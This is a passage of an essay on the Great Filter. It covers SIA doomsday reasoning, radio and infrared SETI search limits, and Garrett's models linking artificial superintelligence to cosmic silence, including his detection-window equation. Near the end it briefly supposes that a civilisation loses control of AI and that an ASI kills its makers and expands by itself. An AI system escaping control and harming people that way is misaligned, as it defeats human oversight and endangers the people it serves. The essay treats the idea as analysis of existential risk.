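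A discovery on Mars could do the same, and Bostrom hopes that we find the planet sterile. If life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, it would have to be common in the Galaxy, and the origin of life could not be the filter. Finding bacteria would rule out only that step, but a vertebrate fossil would rule out nearly every step up to intelligence, and the filter would probably still be ahead of us. If Martian microbes seeded the Earth, however, as in Carter's six-step version, the two planets would share a single origin and we would learn little about how often life begins. An independent origin would also remove most of the uncertainty on which Sandberg and colleagues rely.

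### Does our own existence count as evidence?

*SIA doomsday* (Grace 2010) argues for a late filter without relying on any new discovery. It uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for reasoning from your own existence that gives a possible world more weight the more observers it contains who could be you. Hanson set out the argument in *Very Bad News* on Overcoming Bias. A simple example has three equally likely worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first, before intelligence in the second, and before the colonisation of space in the third. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three do in the third. Three of the five planets where we might be are therefore in the world with the late filter, so its probability rises from one third to three fifths. Hanson wrote that he now "drastically" increased his estimate of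 the danger to humanity.

Unlike the silence, this argument can distinguish short lives from rare beginnings. In the first row of the table, 100 million civilisations pass through our stage, and in the second only a thousand, so the rule favours short lives by 100,000 to one. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* likewise argues that the silence is weak evidence for a late filter, because early filters were plausible all along, but that our existence could be strong evidence for one if the rule is right.

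The rule remains in dispute. In the abstract of a longer work, reprinted in Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), Grace compares three such rules and says that at most one of them is correct. All three make extinction more likely than we would otherwise think, though one gives different results for some parameters. If a few civilisations survived and ran vast numbers of simulations of people like us, their worlds would contain the most observers. A rule that favours worlds with many observers may therefore favour worlds where the filter did not stop everyone. Even if Grace is right, her argument supports a late filter of any kind. That filter could be nuclear war or an engineered disease as easily as AI, and Lewis's objection to an expanding AI would still stand.

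If the rare step is behind us, AI is not needed to explain the silence, though it could still be as dangerous as in Lewis's example. Nobody else in the Galaxy would be at our stage, so the silence would not be evidence of how attempts to build an ASI usually end.

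## What the silence can show, and Garrett's later explanation

Astronomers have listened for only a small part of what could be out there, though the explanations so far take the silence for granted. A search that finds nothing rules out transmitters above a certain power, on the frequencies the telescope recorded, in the directions it faced, while it was observing. The same search would also find nothing if a civilisation's transmitter was slightly too weak, or if its beam swept past the Earth a week later.

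Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, estimated how much of the possible range radio searches had covered. They describe that range as a haystack with eight dimensions. Three give the transmitter's position, and the others are its strength, its frequency, the width of the band it uses, how often the signal repeats, and the signal's polarisation (the direction in which the waves oscillate). The form of the signal would be a ninth, but it is hard to quantify, so they assume a simple, steady signal.

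A complete search of this haystack would find every transmitter within about 33,000 light-years that is at least as strong as the radar of the former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. It would cover frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz and signals up to 20 megahertz wide that repeat at least once a year. By 2018, the large radio searches had together covered 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have searched about 8,000 litres, a volume between that of a large hot tub and a small swimming pool. In 2010, Tarter and colleagues had defined the haystack differently and estimated that one drinking glass had been searched.

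One of those searches, published in 2017, covered 692 nearby stars. If one-megawatt transmitters were spread evenly through space, broadcasting continuously in every direction, the search shows only that they would be more than about 0.9 light-years apart on average, which is less than the distance between stars near the Sun.

*Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) criticizes the haystack fraction for counting every part of the haystack equally, although much of the volume may have almost no chance of containing a signal. The fraction also gives a lot of weight to high frequencies. A tiny fraction therefore doesn't mean that the searches had a tiny chance of success. For Garrett's argument, it is more useful to know how many stars astronomers have checked and what they looked for.

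### The newest radio limits

In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, Margot (2026) counts 70,857 stars that have passed through the beam of the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope since 2016. The telescope picked up about 106 million narrow-band signals, all from human technology. When a search of n stars finds nothing, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/n of such stars have a detectable transmitter. After correcting for signals the software would miss, Margot concludes that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter stronger than 5 × 10¹⁶ watts.

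That figure is the power a transmitter would need if it radiated equally in all directions. A dish concentrates its power into a narrow beam, so Arecibo's radar, which used about a megawatt, counts as 2.2 × 10¹³ watts. Margot's search could detect such a radar up to 415 light-years away.

If the same limit held for all of the Galaxy's 100 billion or so stars, there could still be six million of these very strong transmitters. In Garrett's equation, that many civilisations would correspond to a lifetime of 600 million years. The radio silence is therefore consistent with a lifetime of 200 years, but also with one three million times longer, even if every civilisation has a transmitter over 2,000 times as strong as Arecibo's that points at us all the time. If the beam reached us only a thousandth of the time, Margot's limit would be a thousand times weaker, and about 6 per cent of stars could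 have such a transmitter.

This search would also probably have detected nothing if the Galaxy had 100,000 civilisations. That would be one for every million stars, so we should expect only 0.07 transmitters among the stars in Margot's search.

Narrow-band searches also miss most of what we now transmit, because mobile phones and modern radar spread their power over many frequencies. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for this kind of emission in a sky survey by the Very Large Array in New Mexico. The survey recorded the total power between 2 and 4 gigahertz in up to four snapshots, each lasting a few seconds. Among the stars where Croft could have told a transmitter from natural emission, Croft found one steady source, compared with the 1.3 expected by chance.

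The stars are all within 326 light-years, but the limits are weak. For a typical star, Croft can exclude only transmitters above 8 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 80 times the power of a civilisation that uses energy on the scale of a whole planet (Type I on the Kardashev scale). The survey could detect the Earth's present leakage only within about a quarter of a light-year (16,300 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun), and the nearest star is over four light-years away.

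In 2024, Garrett asked for instruments that can watch the whole sky. Such instruments exist at low frequencies, but they are much less sensitive. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) reports that a search with an antenna array in California could detect an Arecibo-class radar only within 10 to 13 light-years, and an early-warning radar like those on Earth only within less than a tenth of a light-year. The Square Kilometre Array, due in the early 2030s, should detect signals from much farther away. Astronomy (2026) reports an estimate that it could pick up a deliberate message like Arecibo's from 12,000 light-years, and signals like those we send to our spacecraft from 65 light-years.

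Garrett concedes in his 2024 paper that current radio instruments would probably miss a handful of civilisations. On the newer figures, they would probably miss even a hundred thousand, so we should expect radio silence with or without the short lifetimes he proposes for civilisations.

### Searching for heat

Waste heat is a better test for large civilisations. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, whatever the machine does, and warm objects glow in the infrared. The glow doesn't depend on anyone wanting to communicate or on a beam pointing our way.

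Astronomers searching individual stars usually look for a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures much of a star's light. In 2024, Project Hephaistos picked out seven candidates from about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years, as *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) recounts. All seven are small red stars that are too bright in the infrared. Dust around the star or a dusty galaxy far behind it could produce the same excess. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) describes observations of two candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope. Even if all seven were Dyson spheres, only about one in 700,000 of the stars searched would have one. But a single confirmed Dyson sphere would show that some civilisation had survived well beyond the few centuries Garrett suggests.

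Searching whole galaxies allows a much larger survey. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) used infrared measurements of 19,617 galaxies. They conclude that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies could contain a civilisation that turns at least 21 per cent of the starlight from a galaxy like ours into heat at about room temperature.

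Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this method can only set an upper limit on the total infrared light. It can't tell light from machines apart from light from dust. It also excludes galaxies whose infrared colours suggest an active black hole or a burst of star formation, though a real host might have the same colours. But when Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with those galaxies included, the limits hardly changed.

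Curtis and colleagues instead modelled each of 129 galaxies separately, including its stars, dust and black hole. They checked that they could recover artificial signals added to the data, and in galaxies with little star formation they could detect swarms that capture only 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. They found no swarms, but because the sample was small, they could conclude only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of the light.

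These limits matter for Garrett because his birth rate produces a hundred million civilisations in ten billion years. If other galaxies are similar and Huang and colleagues' limit is right, fewer than two in a trillion civilisations have captured a fifth of their galaxy's light. So if civilisations are common, practically none become that large, but if they are very rare, the absence of such large ones needs no further explanation.

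The heat surveys cannot detect a civilisation that uses as little energy as ours, or the small, economical machines that Ivliev describes. We can therefore learn a good deal from the silence about civilisations that use enormous amounts of energy, but very little about any like ours.

### The detection window

Garrett has since offered another explanation, which doesn't require civilisations to die. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) starts from Carl Sagan's 1973 idea that a civilisation a thousand years ahead of us might be undetectable because its technology is so different. Garrett makes the length of the detectable phase depend on how fast technology advances.

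Garrett uses our own radio emissions as an example in *SETI's blind spot* (2026). From about 1930 to 1990, a small number of powerful, narrow-band broadcasting stations produced most of the Earth's radio signal. Since then, vast numbers of weak digital devices have taken over, but most SETI searches still look for the older kind of signal.

The model describes a civilisation's technology by one number, K, which grows exponentially from a starting value K₀ at a rate α:

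K(t) = K₀ e^(αt)

Our instruments can detect the civilisation only while K lies between Kmin, below which its signals are too weak, and Kmax, above which it uses methods we don't know how to look for. It reaches these levels at the times

t₁ = (1/α) ln(Kmin/K₀) and t₂ = (1/α) ln(Kmax/K₀)

The difference is the detection window, τd, in which K₀ cancels out:

τd = (1/α) ln(Kmax/Kmin)

Since α is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the window is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between Kmin and Kmax. Garrett assumes that technology improves by a factor of a million over this range. That takes about twenty doublings, so the window lasts about twenty doubling times.

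| Doubling time | Growth rate α, per year | Detection window τd | Detectable civilisations, 0.01 τd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years (before industry) | 0.007 | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years (late twentieth century) | 0.03 | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years (early AI) | 0.14 | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year (ASI) | 0.7 | 20 years | 0.2 |

The factor of a million is a guess, but a much larger factor would lengthen the window relatively little. A factor of 10¹⁵ would take fifty doublings instead of twenty, so the window would be only two and a half times as long.

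The last column comes from the Drake equation. Garrett uses the same values as in 2024 but replaces L with τd, which gives N ≈ 0.01 τd. For a window of 100 to 200 years, N is again one or two. In 2024, N was the number of civilisations alive and communicating, but now it is the number we could detect, and there may be many more. If each lasted a million years and had a window of 100 years, we could detect only one in ten thousand of those alive. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter" and writes that the silence need not point to "rarity or self-destruction".

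### Does the window close?

Nobody has measured K. The two longer doubling times come from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge grew, and the five-year figure is Garrett's judgement, based partly on the progress of AI models and computer chips. Garrett accepts that any single technology usually grows fast and then levels off, but he replies that new technologies keep taking over from old ones, and that AI speeds up all of them, at least until they reach physical limits. But a civilisation's window closes only if it gets past Kmax. If its technology levels off before that, it stays detectable for as long as it survives, so its lifespan matters again.

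Civilisations may also keep their beacons. Garrett points out that a narrow-band signal remains an efficient way to attract attention however advanced the sender is, and that an AI could build much better transmitters than ours. Human practice partly supports this. Astronomers still use pure radio tones to track asteroids, and Margot has personally sent more than 85 hours of them over about twenty years. But that is roughly one hour in two thousand, and in a narrow beam, so the signals would be easy to miss.

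A few long-running beacons could add more to the number of detectable signals at any time than all the short windows combined, just as a few long-lived survivors would raise the average L. If one civilisation in a hundred left a beacon running for ten million years, about 1,000 beacons would be transmitting at any time. Garrett says we might expect to have detected such long-lived signals already. But on Margot's figures, the search would almost certainly have missed 1,000 beacons among 100 billion stars, so we don't yet need a closing window to explain why we have heard nothing in radio.

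Garrett's proposal for future searches also complicates the idea of a window. In another 2026 paper, which Croft used as a benchmark, he estimates that a Type I civilisation's broadband radio leakage would be about a thousand times as strong as ours, because leakage grows with power use. If so, a civilisation becomes harder to find with a narrow-band search as it advances but easier to find with a broadband one, so Kmax is different for each kind of signal.

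The difficulty is greatest with waste heat. Garrett recommends looking for it because it is detectable whatever technology produces it, and in the 2025 paper he expects large structures around stars to last for millions of years. The objection that a successor should be visible therefore returns in a stronger form. The new account allows a Galaxy full of long-lived civilisations with enormous abilities, and we have to explain why practically none of them use enough energy for us to notice. Garrett mentions that some may choose to leave little trace, but nearly all of them would have to do so to explain why we have not detected them.

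The infrared results therefore fit better with a Galaxy where wars destroy civilisations early than with one full of old, powerful civilisations. But they fit just as well with a Galaxy where civilisations hardly ever arise.

### What Garrett changed

In the later papers, AI can now make a civilisation fall silent without destroying it, by speeding up its technology until our instruments have nothing familiar to detect. The recommendations have changed accordingly, from regulating AI and settling other planets to searching for broadband signals, waste heat and anything else that looks out of place.

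Garrett has not withdrawn the 2024 argument, though. He cites that paper in 2025 when he considers losing control of AI, and adds that a post-biological civilisation might then develop and expand by itself. The 2024 replacement scenario lacked this account of what the machines do next. His addition also means that we cannot tell from the detection window whether the makers survive. An ASI could kill them and then become undetectable, and both papers would be right about that civilisation. The papers compete only as explanations of the silence, because a short enough detection window would account for it even if no makers died.

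heise online's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations' Communication Undetectable for Too Short a Time?* calls the newer theory much more optimistic and says that nobody can confirm or falsify either one at present. It is more optimistic about civilisations in general, but less clearly so about us. At the end of the 2025 paper, Garrett wonders whether human intelligence will still be around to see the results of the search, and suggests that our machines may end up looking for theirs.

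In an interview in the University of Manchester's *Science or just fiction* (2026), Garrett says that we could hardly expect to detect a civilisation 10,000 years ahead of us with our "stone age technology". The interviewer calls this his favourite theory. Garrett doesn't discuss the objections to his 2024 paper there, and he seems not to have answered Gilster, Wilman and colleagues or his other critics in public.
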